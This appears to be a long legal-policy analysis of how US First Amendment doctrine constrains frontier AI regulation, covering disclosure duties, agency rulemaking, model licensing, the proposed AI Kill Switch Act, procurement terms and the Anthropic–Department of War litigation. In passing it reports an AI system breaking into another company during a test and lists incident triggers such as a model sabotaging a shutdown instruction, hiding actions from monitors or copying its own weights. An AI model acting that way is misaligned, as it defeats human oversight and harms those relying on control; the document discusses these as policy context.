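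A court might also tell the state, as one told California about emissions, that it could regulate the danger directly. A mandatory limit on what a model can do burdens a developer's speech less than a required report does, which is what matters under the First Amendment, even though it burdens the developer far more overall. The state can answer that it doesn't yet know enough to write such limits and needs the reports to learn. A drafter could strengthen that answer by including the direct duties that the state does know how to write, such as securing model weights.

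A Ninth Circuit panel seems likely to uphold the requirement that companies describe their current practices, but to apply strict scrutiny to at least some of the required risk forecasts. A New York court could easily uphold the entire framework.

### How to write the duty

A drafter can get much of the same information without requiring a forecast. Suppose a bill contains this clause:

> A large frontier developer shall publish its assessment of the catastrophic risk posed by each new model.

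The developer has to give its view on a contested question, and the clause gives no clue about how much detail is enough. A safer version would require the underlying facts:

> For each new model, a large frontier developer shall publish the tests it has run of the model's ability to help build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the date and result of each test, and any restriction it placed on the model because of the results. A developer that has run no such test shall publish that fact. The developer may describe the tests in its own terms, add any comment, and leave out details that would help someone build a weapon.

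A company that thinks the whole subject is overblown can comply without pretending otherwise. If its model raised novices' success rate on a planning exercise from 20% to 35%, it must publish those numbers but can argue that they don't matter. The clause also lets a state lawyer answer Forrest's question, because it requires only a short list of facts, all about one defined danger.

Sokhansanj and Arnold recommend linking the required disclosures to a product, and a legislature needs to support that link with more than a sentence in the bill's preamble. Business customers may use test results and information about security practices to choose a supplier, and the legislature can collect testimony from them before it votes. It shouldn't claim that the disclosures prevent deceptive marketing unless it has examples, as California learned in *Sanchez*.

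A disclosure law needs an exemption for trade secrets. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security from published documents, as long as they describe what they removed and why. AB 2013 has no such exemption, which let xAI add a property claim to its speech claim. The law should also put the requirements to publish forecasts and records in separate sections, so that a court can strike down the forecast requirement and leave the records requirement in place.

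Illinois could reduce a similar problem with its audit summaries, which developers must post on their websites. The auditor could instead file the report with the state, which could publish it. The First Amendment doesn't stop a government from speaking for itself, and in *NIFLA* the Supreme Court suggested that California advertise its own services instead of making pregnancy centres do it.

Under the facts-only clause, a developer could run easy tests or none at all, and the developer that tested most thoroughly might look the most dangerous. Adding a separate duty to test would help. But readers would still lose the developer's overall judgement, and the people who built a model often understand its test results much better than anyone who reads them later.

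### Reporting to the government instead of the public

A state that wants those judgements could have developers send them confidentially to an agency. SB 53 already does this for risks from internal use by requiring large developers to send summaries to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Confidential reporting avoids making a company announce an opinion to its customers. It also lets the state receive details that nobody should publish, such as exactly which steps a model can help with in making a pathogen.

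The First Amendment still applies to a reporting duty when the reports are confidential, though. In *NetChoice* (2024), California argued that the confidentiality of the reports on risks to children mattered, but the Ninth Circuit answered that businesses still had to write them. The court cited *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the Supreme Court struck down California's demand that charities give the attorney general their major donors' names, even though the state had promised not to publish the names.

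Other courts have been more willing to allow required reports. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager argued that having to report its holdings to the federal securities regulator violated its free speech rights. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, rejected the claim, partly because only the regulator would see the reports. Governments could hardly collect taxes or investigate plane crashes if every form they required had to pass strict scrutiny. The case probably differs from *NetChoice* because a list of shares contains facts, while the reports in *NetChoice* contained opinions about content harmful to children. Confidentiality should therefore do more to protect a law that requires factual reports than one that requires forecasts, although the second kind of law is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge.

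A confidential report also can't inform customers, so the state loses its easiest argument that the report is commercial speech. It would have to argue instead that officials need the report to do their jobs. That argument is fairly convincing if the agency can act on what it reads, and much less so if it only files the reports. Confidential reporting also makes any duty to publish easier to challenge, because a developer can argue that it is a less restrictive way to get the same information. A legislature that requires both should explain what publication adds.

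Public reports have considerable advantages over reports that only an agency sees. Outside researchers can spot a badly designed test that an agency with few specialists would miss. Employees can compare what the company does with what it has promised, which makes whistleblower protection more useful. Companies that would ignore a private letter from an official may fix a problem that a newspaper could report. If the reports are secret, the public can't tell whether the agency is acting on them.

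California gives the public a partial substitute. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of incident reports with the developers' identities removed. Because there are so few large developers, the office may have to leave out a lot of detail to keep them anonymous. A stronger law would require developers to publish test records and send their forecasts to the agency, which would issue its own assessment of the danger. Developers wouldn't have to endorse that assessment, but the agency would need staff who could judge a frontier model, and those people are scarce and expensive.

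## Leaving the details to an agency, and licensing models

An agency with the staff to evaluate frontier models could also write the rules for them. The legislature would pass a short statute identifying the danger and the companies covered, and the agency would decide how those companies must test and secure their models.

Leaving the details to an agency has advantages in a speech case. If the statute only requires "safeguards against catastrophic misuse, as the agency specifies", a developer can't point to any statement it forces or answer it forbids on the day the statute passes, and a court may dismiss an early suit as premature. The agency then has to build a technical record, because it normally publishes a draft rule, collects comments and explains its choices. The government's lawyers will therefore already have evidence when a judge asks for it a few weeks into a lawsuit. California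 did not have that evidence for Scope 3 emissions. Specialists can also write narrower rules than legislators can, such as one that names a particular test. If a court strikes down a rule, the agency can write another without waiting for the next legislative session.

Lawmakers differ widely in how much they delegate to agencies. Under SB 53, California's agencies mostly receive reports and recommend legislative changes, while New York's new RAISE office can write its own rules. In Congress, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) set disclosure requirements for high-impact models. According to Sokhansanj and Arnold, these would cover where training data come from, how developers train the models, and whether they collect data from users. What the FTC requires developers to disclose could determine which First Amendment test applies, since courts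 review requirements to state facts more leniently than requirements to state opinions.

### When discretion is the defect

A short statute can also leave an official free to decide who may speak. The city of Lakewood, Ohio, let its mayor grant or refuse yearly permits for newspaper boxes on public property, on any terms he thought "necessary and reasonable". The *Plain Dealer* sued without applying for a permit. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed the suit and ruled that the mayor had too much discretion. The Court didn't wait to see how he used the power, for two reasons. A newspaper that needs the mayor's permission every year may soften its coverage of him. And if he refuses a permit because of the paper's views, he can easily give another reason, which a court will struggle to disprove.

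*Lakewood* applies only to laws closely connected to expression. The Court gave building permit laws as an example of laws that officials can rarely use for censorship. An agency's power to approve the locks on a data centre is like the power to grant a building permit, but its power to decide whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public is much closer to the city of Lakewood's control over newspaper boxes. A statute that let an agency demand "reasonable measures" against "harmful outputs" would probably give officials too much discretion, as Lakewood's ordinance did.

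If a statute doesn't adequately limit an agency's discretion, the agency may be able to cure the defect itself. The Court refused to assume that the mayor would follow unwritten limits, but said that a binding administrative interpretation could supply them. A drafter can therefore provide that no duty takes effect until the agency adopts specific written criteria. The statute should still set the outer limits, because a later administration could rewrite the criteria.

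### Attacks on the delegation itself

Challengers can also argue that the legislature gave an agency too much power, whether or not the law affects speech. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides a matter of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a plan that would have moved electricity generation away from coal, because the Clean Air Act didn't clearly authorise it. Mark and Scher have no doubt that the doctrine would apply to a federal system for approving AI models. They think the Defense Production Act, which President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on, is too risky a basis for one, since Congress wrote it mainly to secure supplies for national defence. Congress could leave the technical standards to the agency, but it would have to state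 explicitly that the agency can refuse or withdraw approval, which makes it harder to write a short statute that gives challengers little to attack.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the rule that courts should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear federal statute. If Congress didn't say whether "frontier developer" includes a company that fine-tunes someone else's model, a judge would now decide. But the Court accepted that Congress can expressly give an agency authority to define a term. Judges then mainly check that the agency stayed within that authority. A drafter who wants the agency to define "frontier developer" should therefore write that authority into the statute.

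The nondelegation doctrine forbids Congress from handing over its lawmaking power altogether. The Supreme Court hasn't struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935, and in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) it declined, by six votes to three, to make the doctrine stricter. The case concerned the Federal Communications Commission's power to set contributions to a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. The majority asked whether Congress had made clear what policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. A statute directing an agency to reduce the risk of mass-casualty attacks by securing and testing frontier models should easily meet that test, but one directing it to make AI "safe and beneficial" would be easier to attack.

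Giving licensing to an independent commission, as some drafters would like, does not reliably protect it from politics at the federal level. In September 2025 the Supreme Court let President Trump remove an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, while it reconsidered a 1935 precedent that had protected such officials from dismissal without cause. Trump had already ordered independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. A drafter should assume that a federal AI regulator will answer to the president, and should rely on written criteria and court review to prevent political decisions.

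None of these four doctrines binds state agencies, because they come from federal statutes or from the Constitution's division of power within the federal government. *Lakewood* does bind the states. State courts also apply their own limits on delegation, and New York's can be strict. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), its highest court struck down a health council's smoking rules, partly because the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on any. In 2014 it used similar reasoning to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. The legislature dropped distilled models from the RAISE Act, so if the RAISE office tried to cover them by rule, a developer could cite *Boreali* against it. California's courts are more permissive as long as the legislature settles the fundamental policy and provides safeguards against abuse.

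### Rulemaking is slower than model releases

Leading developers release new models every few months, while a federal rule takes most of a year. Mark and Scher allow up to 90 days for the White House budget office to review a significant draft, 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to 90 days for a second review. These steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to write the rule and answer the comments. A complex rule may need a 180-day comment period.

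The Paperwork Reduction Act adds another process when an agency puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies. A rule for the dozen or so frontier developers would just meet that threshold. Mark and Scher say the process can take up to 208 days, but the stages they list add up to 268, because their total omits the budget office's final 60-day review. The two processes can overlap, but a rule that named particular tests could still be out of date before it took effect.

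Congress can shorten the rulemaking process. It can exempt an agency from budget-office review, expressly or by setting a deadline too short to allow it, and it can waive public comment. An agency can also skip comment for "good cause", and Mark and Scher cite a 2012 government survey that found agencies issued about a third of federal rules without advance notice. A federal appeals court let aviation officials skip comment when they barred people deemed security risks from holding pilot's licences after the September 11 attacks. But a judge blocked the federal mask rule for public transport during the Covid pandemic, partly because health officials had misused the exception.

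Skipping public comment also weakens the agency's position in a speech case, because the comments and the agency's answers supply much of the evidence that made delegation attractive. It seems better for the agency to use full rulemaking to define the dangers and the grounds for refusing approval, which change slowly. Congress could let it update the technical test methods, which change quickly, by a faster route, because a new test method rarely changes what anyone may say.

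### Licensing a model before release

Licensing is the strongest version of delegation, in which a developer may not train or release a model until an official approves. Mark and Scher propose a system based on aircraft certification, drug trials and nuclear reactor permits. They would let a regulator control training, the publication of weights and online access, and would make developers show that a model is safe at each stage.

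If a model is speech or a tool for speech, licensing it is a prior restraint. Courts are more suspicious of such rules than of punishment afterwards, because an official can suppress speech simply by delaying, and the public never learns what it missed. The leading case on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors, and Ronald Freedman showed one without doing so. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. It noted that in an earlier dispute the Maryland courts had taken six months to clear a film, and it required three safeguards:

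- the censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time;
- the court must decide promptly, and any restraint before then must be brief;
- the censor must prove that the law can forbid the film.

Later cases relaxed these rules for some licences. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), which concerned sexually oriented businesses, three justices thought the city didn't have to start the court case, because an applicant whose whole business was at stake would be willing to sue. That reasoning fits frontier developers, which can afford lawyers.

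In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court went further and unanimously held that a content-neutral permit scheme doesn't need the *Freedman* safeguards. Chicago required a permit for park events with more than 50 people, and campaigners for legal marijuana had challenged the scheme for lacking those safeguards. Officials could refuse a permit only on listed grounds, such as unpaid damage from an earlier event, and had to decide within 28 days at most. The Court still required standards clear enough to guide officials and to let a judge review their decisions.

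A licence that depended on whether a developer had secured its weights should get the lighter *Thomas* rule. A licence that depends on what the model can do is a harder case. Mark and Scher argue that safety tests check for dangerous conduct, such as a model seeking power or deceiving its overseers, and so can be content-neutral. They admit that a court may disagree, since most tests examine text. They also mention research in which training a model to write insecure code made it malicious on unrelated subjects. Safety training could have side effects too, and a developer might complain that a licence condition had changed its model's politics. An essay in Lawfare rejects the distinction between conduct and speech, and argues that language models are "pure speech" entitled to strict scrutiny.

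Mark and Scher think licensing could survive even strict scrutiny. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court didn't require proof that either terrorist group in the case was about to attack the United States, so the government can sometimes act on a prediction. Mark and Scher expect judges to find the risk of bioweapons more convincing than the risk of losing control of AI. Their argument is plausible, but *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents the analysis as a starting point, and no court has considered a licence for AI models.

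Since nobody knows which rule a court will choose, it makes sense to include the *Freedman* safeguards anyway. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends First Amendment protections in any licensing system for weights, whether or not weights are speech. A clause might read:

> The agency may refuse to approve a model only if it finds, from written test results, that the model can break into computer systems or copy its own weights to outside computers without human direction, and that the developer's controls do not prevent this. If the agency does not refuse within 30 days of receiving the results, the developer may release the model. If the agency refuses, it must apply to the court within five days to uphold the refusal, and it bears the burden of proof. A refusal lapses after 60 days unless the court has upheld it.

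These deadlines would reduce safety somewhat, because a dangerous model could be released if a short-staffed agency or a slow court missed one. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, which nobody can recall. A legislature could therefore require advance approval only for open release, and rely on orders issued after release for models that developers host themselves. But developers have their best claim to be speaking when they publish weights, so the part of the licence that matters most for safety would face the strongest challenge.

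New York's filing and fee requirement for large frontier developers looks like a licence, but it is much easier to defend than a licence that depends on an official's judgement. The developer only has to complete a form, and the case about currency-trading software upheld a similar duty to register. The fee could be open to challenge if officials could vary it as they liked, because the Supreme Court struck down a parade fee for that reason in *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992).

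### Classifying research is harder

Some people worried about AI would also let the government classify research, so that a rival or a terrorist couldn't learn how to build a dangerous system. The precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even in a private laboratory.

Mark and Scher think a court would treat an order against publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint. The main precedent is the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times v. United States* (1971), in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take the test to be whether publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. Those words come from Justice Potter Stewart's concurrence, not the Court's short opinion, but they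 are now the usual shorthand for how much the government must prove.

The government has met that standard in one notable case. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order.

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated destruction by AI. The government now has better evidence of danger, including an OpenAI system's break-in at another company in July 2026. That evidence would help the government defend a licensing requirement. It would help much less in defending a restriction on a research paper, because the government would have to show what that particular paper would cause, and a new training method is several steps away from any attack. Secrecy would also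 be harder to maintain than it was for nuclear weapons. Someone who learns how to design a bomb still needs scarce materials, while someone who learns a better training method may need only computers.

### Power to order a shutdown

U.S. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on 23 July. It would require the companies behind the largest commercial AI systems to keep the ability to stop those systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to limit or shut down a system after a "covered incident". A company that defied an order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year, but it was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

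The bill's drafting suits *Loper Bright* and the major questions doctrine well because it expressly grants the shutdown power and requires the department to update its definitions of covered companies and systems. The bill gives the department 90 days to make its first rules, which would be very fast, and doesn't expressly waive public comment.

Most of the triggers concern conduct, so *Arcara*, the case about closing a bookshop used for prostitution, should help the government. An incident includes sabotage of a shutdown instruction, hiding an action from a monitoring system, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage. But it also includes any "loss-of-control scenario", which the bill defines as a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. A chatbot that kept steering users towards criticism of the president, against its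 developer's wishes, would arguably qualify. An order could also make a company suspend any user the department considers likely to break the company's terms of service, and many companies' terms restrict lawful speech. Both provisions give officials the kind of discretion the Court rejected in *Lakewood*. Congress could fix them by limiting loss of control to the bill's specific examples, such as a system getting unauthorised access to its own weights, and by allowing suspensions only to stop the incident that prompted the order.

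The bill's procedure is much harsher on the company than *Freedman* would allow for a film:

| | *Freedman* | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must go to court? | The censor | The company |
| Time limit on officials | Short and fixed | Five days to answer a request to reconsider |
| If officials don't answer | They can't keep blocking the film | The order stays in force |
| Time limit on the court | Prompt decision required | None |

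The difference is partly justified, because an order would follow a dangerous event, and a system that has escaped control can do a lot of harm in a week. An emergency order could take effect immediately and still expire after, say, 14 days unless a judge extended it.

The bill also has a gap on the safety side. It excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others. It might therefore not have covered the July break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed days before the sponsors introduced the bill. As Broadband Breakfast points out, the break-in began inside an OpenAI test and involved an unreleased model.

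### Pressure without a formal order

An agency can control a company without using any formal power. For example, in June 2026 President Trump signed an order that invited AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). An essay in Just Security emphasises a clause which says that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

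Within weeks the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic said it couldn't check users' nationality in real time. It suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month (Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026)). OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

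The Center for American Progress calls the result de facto licensing. The arrangement lacks the safeguards in *Freedman* and even the clear standards that *Thomas* requires. By mid-October the administration hadn't published its framework for the reviews, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, couldn't establish which models the framework covered. Federal export law also exempts most such decisions from public comment and ordinary court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim.

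The main limit on informal pressure is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the RAISE office. The National Rifle Association alleged that she had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this, if true, violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten a company they regulate to punish or suppress someone's views. Courts consider the official's tone and power, whether the official mentioned consequences, and whether the company took the message as a threat.

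*Vullo* would clearly apply if an official hinted that a model would be approved sooner if it spoke more favorably of the governor. It probably wouldn't apply to a request to delay a model because it is good at hacking, since such a request isn't aimed at anyone's views. Even a strong claim may achieve little. A federal appeals court later held that Vullo herself was immune from damages because the law hadn't been clear enough when she acted, and a company that needs a regulator's goodwill for its next model has good reason not to sue.

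A statute can make this kind of pressure harder to apply. It could require officials to put in writing every request to delay or change a model, state the legal basis, and publish the request once any security risk has passed. It could also forbid them from asking for changes to a model's answers on subjects other than the dangers the statute lists.

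## Conditions on government contracts and funding

Governments also buy from AI companies, and as buyers they can set terms that they would have to defend in court if they imposed them as regulators. A state can refuse to buy any model that its developer hasn't tested and secured. It can put the same terms into research grants, or into the rules for using public computing clusters such as CalCompute, which SB 53 directs California officials to plan. A company that dislikes the terms can sell to someone else without facing a fine or limits on what it publishes. An agency can also change its contract terms much faster than a legislature can change a statute.

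The main limit on these conditions is the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the rule that government may not use a benefit to make people give up a constitutional right. Nobody has a right to a government contract, but a city couldn't hire only plumbers who promise to praise the mayor. Every contract restricts the supplier somehow, and courts distinguish unconstitutional conditions from ordinary terms mostly by asking what the money is for.

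### Paying for a service or controlling the supplier

The Supreme Court said in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (*AOSI*, 2013) that a funding condition may define what the government is paying for but may not control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. Congress had offered organisations money to fight HIV and AIDS abroad if they adopted a policy "explicitly opposing prostitution". Some organisations feared that this would alienate the sex workers they were trying to help. The Court struck the requirement down because an organisation can't profess a belief when it spends public money and disown it the rest of the time. The government suggested that a separate affiliate could express the opposing view, but the Court answered that a closely linked affiliate would make the recipient look hypocritical, while a distant one couldn't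 express the recipient's own views.

The government has broad power to restrict speech within a programme it funds. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court considered federal regulations that barred family-planning projects receiving federal grants from counselling patients about abortion. The Court upheld them by five votes to four because they applied only to the funded project and left the organisation free to discuss abortion elsewhere with other money. A law that barred every clinic from discussing abortion, regardless of funding, would almost certainly have been struck down.

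*Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001) shows that a funding condition can be unconstitutional even when it governs speech inside the funded programme. Congress paid for lawyers to represent poor people in welfare cases but barred them from arguing that a welfare law was invalid. The Court struck down the restriction, also by five to four, because the lawyers spoke for their clients, not the government, and the restriction kept legitimate arguments from judges.

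For AI, a lot depends on who will use the model. An agency that buys a model to summarise its own files is paying for help with its own work, so it can be selective about what the model writes. A state that lends computing time to university researchers is supporting other people's research, which is closer to *Velazquez*. In a similar case a few months after *Rust*, Stanford University objected to a contract for artificial heart research that let officials block publication of preliminary results, and a federal judge in Washington held the clause unconstitutional. A safety condition on public computing should therefore require researchers to secure the weights they train, but shouldn't let officials veto their papers.

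The government has more freedom to set conditions on conduct than on speech. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools had restricted military recruiters to protest the exclusion of openly gay people from the armed forces. Congress made their universities' federal funding depend on giving the recruiters the same access as other employers. The Court unanimously upheld the condition because giving recruiters access is conduct, and the schools could still criticise the policy. It added that Congress could have required equal access directly, so it could also require it in return for funding. By the same reasoning, a safety duty that would survive a First Amendment challenge as a law should also survive one as a contract term.

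### One condition in three versions

Suppose a state wants to buy a frontier model and attaches a schedule of security standards to the contract. The narrowest version covers only what the state receives:

> The supplier shall meet the standards in Schedule 1 for the model it delivers, and shall give the agency the results of an independent test of whether that model can break into computer systems without human direction.

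A broader version uses the contract to reach the rest of the business:

> The supplier shall meet the standards in Schedule 1 for every frontier model it develops, whoever uses it.

A legislature that wants allies might go further:

> The supplier shall adopt and publish a policy stating that frontier AI poses a risk of catastrophe and that governments should regulate it.

The delivered-model clause would very likely survive a First Amendment challenge because it describes the product the state is paying for, and a supplier that thinks the danger is imaginary can still say so. Even a term about what the model may tell agency staff would probably survive, since the state would be shaping a tool for its own use.

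Extending the standards to every model is riskier, and the degree of risk depends on what Schedule 1 contains. If it only requires the supplier to secure its model weights, the state can rely on *FAIR*. If it also limits what the supplier's chatbots may tell the public, the state is using a contract to control outputs it isn't buying. A court that considers those outputs speech would probably strike down that limit under *AOSI*.

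The every-model clause is also vulnerable to federal preemption. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), Wisconsin had refused to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law. The Supreme Court treated this as regulation rather than ordinary purchasing, and held that federal law preempted it. If Congress bars state AI laws, the every-model clause would be much more exposed than the delivered-model clause. A drafter could reduce both the First Amendment and preemption risks by covering only models that share servers or staff accounts with the delivered one, because a thief who got into those could steal the state's model too.

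A contract condition that requires a supplier to endorse a policy would almost certainly fail a First Amendment challenge, because it differs from the pledge struck down in *AOSI* only in its subject. It would also do very little for safety, since a supplier can praise regulation and still guard its model weights poorly.

### What governments have asked suppliers for

The best-known federal purchasing rule for AI concerns bias rather than catastrophic risk. President Trump's order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, lets agencies buy only language models that follow two principles. Models must be "truth-seeking", which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A supplier can satisfy the neutrality principle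 by disclosing the instructions and evaluations that shape the model. If the supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the model.

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* in December 2025. Under this guidance, agencies must ask each supplier for its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model, guidance for users, and a way to report bad answers. They can ask for more, including the results of bias tests and details of any changes the developer made to satisfy another government's rules, which, read literally, include California's. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires after two years unless the budget office renews it.

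The government would have a good defence if a developer challenged these terms, because they apply to the models that agencies buy and not to AI that a contractor uses in its own office. The developer's best reply would be that it trains one model for everybody, so a rule about the government's version is in practice a rule about the public's. The clinics in *Rust*, by contrast, could keep their funded projects separate from their other work. But some developers already sell the government a distinct version, as Anthropic does with Claude Gov, which weakens this argument. The neutrality principle is also vague, and a supplier that fears being charged for its model's removal may change more answers than the order requires.

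Drafters of a safety law can borrow the order's structure without its vagueness. Agencies already collect summary documents that often list a model's risks and how the developer reduced them, so an agency could add a security test to the same request. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. A safety version should use outside testers and apply to contract renewals as well as new contracts.

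State rules are milder. California's procurement guidelines, which followed a 2023 order by Governor Newsom, require bidders to disclose generative AI in their products and agencies to assess the risks before buying. A 2023 Connecticut statute requires policies on how state agencies buy AI systems and check them for unlawful discrimination. Neither focuses on catastrophic harm, so the delivered-model clause would be new in both states.

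### Punishing a supplier for what it says

Even if a contract's terms are proper, a government can misuse it by dropping a supplier that criticises the government. In two cases decided on the same day in 1996, the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protects contractors from such retaliation. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, a rubbish haulier in Kansas said that his county had ended his contract because he criticised its commissioners. In *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, an Illinois city stopped calling a towing company after its owner refused to donate to the mayor's campaign and backed the mayor's opponent. In cases like *Umbehr*, judges weigh the supplier's interest in speaking against the government's interest in getting the work done, a test that courts first used for public employees.

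The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War, is the most important application of these cases to AI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the facts. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy barred the department from using Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly defended them.

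On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to accept. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

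Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two statutes, each with its own route for review. The courts have ruled four times:

| Date in 2026 | Court | Result | First Amendment basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court, California | Blocked the measures during the case | Probable retaliation for criticism in the press |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the designation before it | Mainly the balance of harms, not the speech claim |
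| 27 August | District court, California | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims | Retaliation, on undisputed facts |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the designation, 2–1 | No retaliation, because the refused contract term was the cause |

In March, Judge Rita Lin in California wrote that punishing Anthropic for drawing public attention to the dispute was "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", in an opinion that *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* reprints. In August she relied heavily on the department's four-page memo, which partly justified the designation by citing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin wasn't persuaded. The two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department praised the product and gave Anthropic a top-secret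 clearance. Shortly before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use a law that would treat the company as essential to national security.

Lin refused to apply the *Umbehr* balancing test because it covers a government acting as a customer, as when it ends a contract. Telling private companies not to deal with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to the military, is regulation. She held that the government would lose even under the balancing test, and cited *NRA v. Vullo* to reject the argument that a dispute about business terms can't involve speech.

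The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explains that the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, was reviewing only a designation under the other statute. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court in April described Anthropic's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company and was reluctant to manage military suppliers during an active conflict. In the court's September opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas agreed with Lin that Anthropic's advocacy is protected speech and that the exclusion was serious enough to support a claim, but he found no causal link between the two. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reprints his timeline, in which Anthropic had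 called for limits on military AI since its founding and still won the $200 million agreement. Amodei published a long essay on the subject in January, and the department kept negotiating. The department acted only after the company refused the term. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the statute didn't authorise the designation, so she didn't reach the speech claim.

Calvert (2026), in *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, described Anthropic's claim as one about punishment for expressing its safety views and for sticking to them. The D.C. Circuit later separated the two, protecting Anthropic's expression of its views but not its refusal to abandon them. The court's timeline explains well why Anthropic's relationship with the department broke down when it did, but Lin's account better explains why the department used a supply-chain statute when it could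 have bought from someone else. The two judgments can coexist for now because they concern different designations, and the designation Lin blocked came with much broader measures.

Neither case is finished. The government was expected to appeal Lin's August ruling, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), and Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the other case. Anthropic warned in its petition that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

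If the D.C. Circuit's reasoning survives, it will also help governments that want stricter safeguards. A state could end its contract with a supplier that refuses a security test and defend the decision by showing that the refusal was the reason. Even under Lin's ruling, the department remains "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". An agency that wants its decision to hold up under both opinions should write down the term it needs and why, keep the supplier's public statements out of its reasons, and take no action against the supplier beyond ending the contract.

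### Terms that remove safeguards

The Anthropic dispute was about a government using its buying power to loosen a developer's safety limits. The demand extended beyond Anthropic, since Hegseth had ordered in January that every department contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term. In March the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, proposed a similar term for its own contracts. According to Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, the draft gave the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and overrode any conflicting supplier terms, including safety policies.

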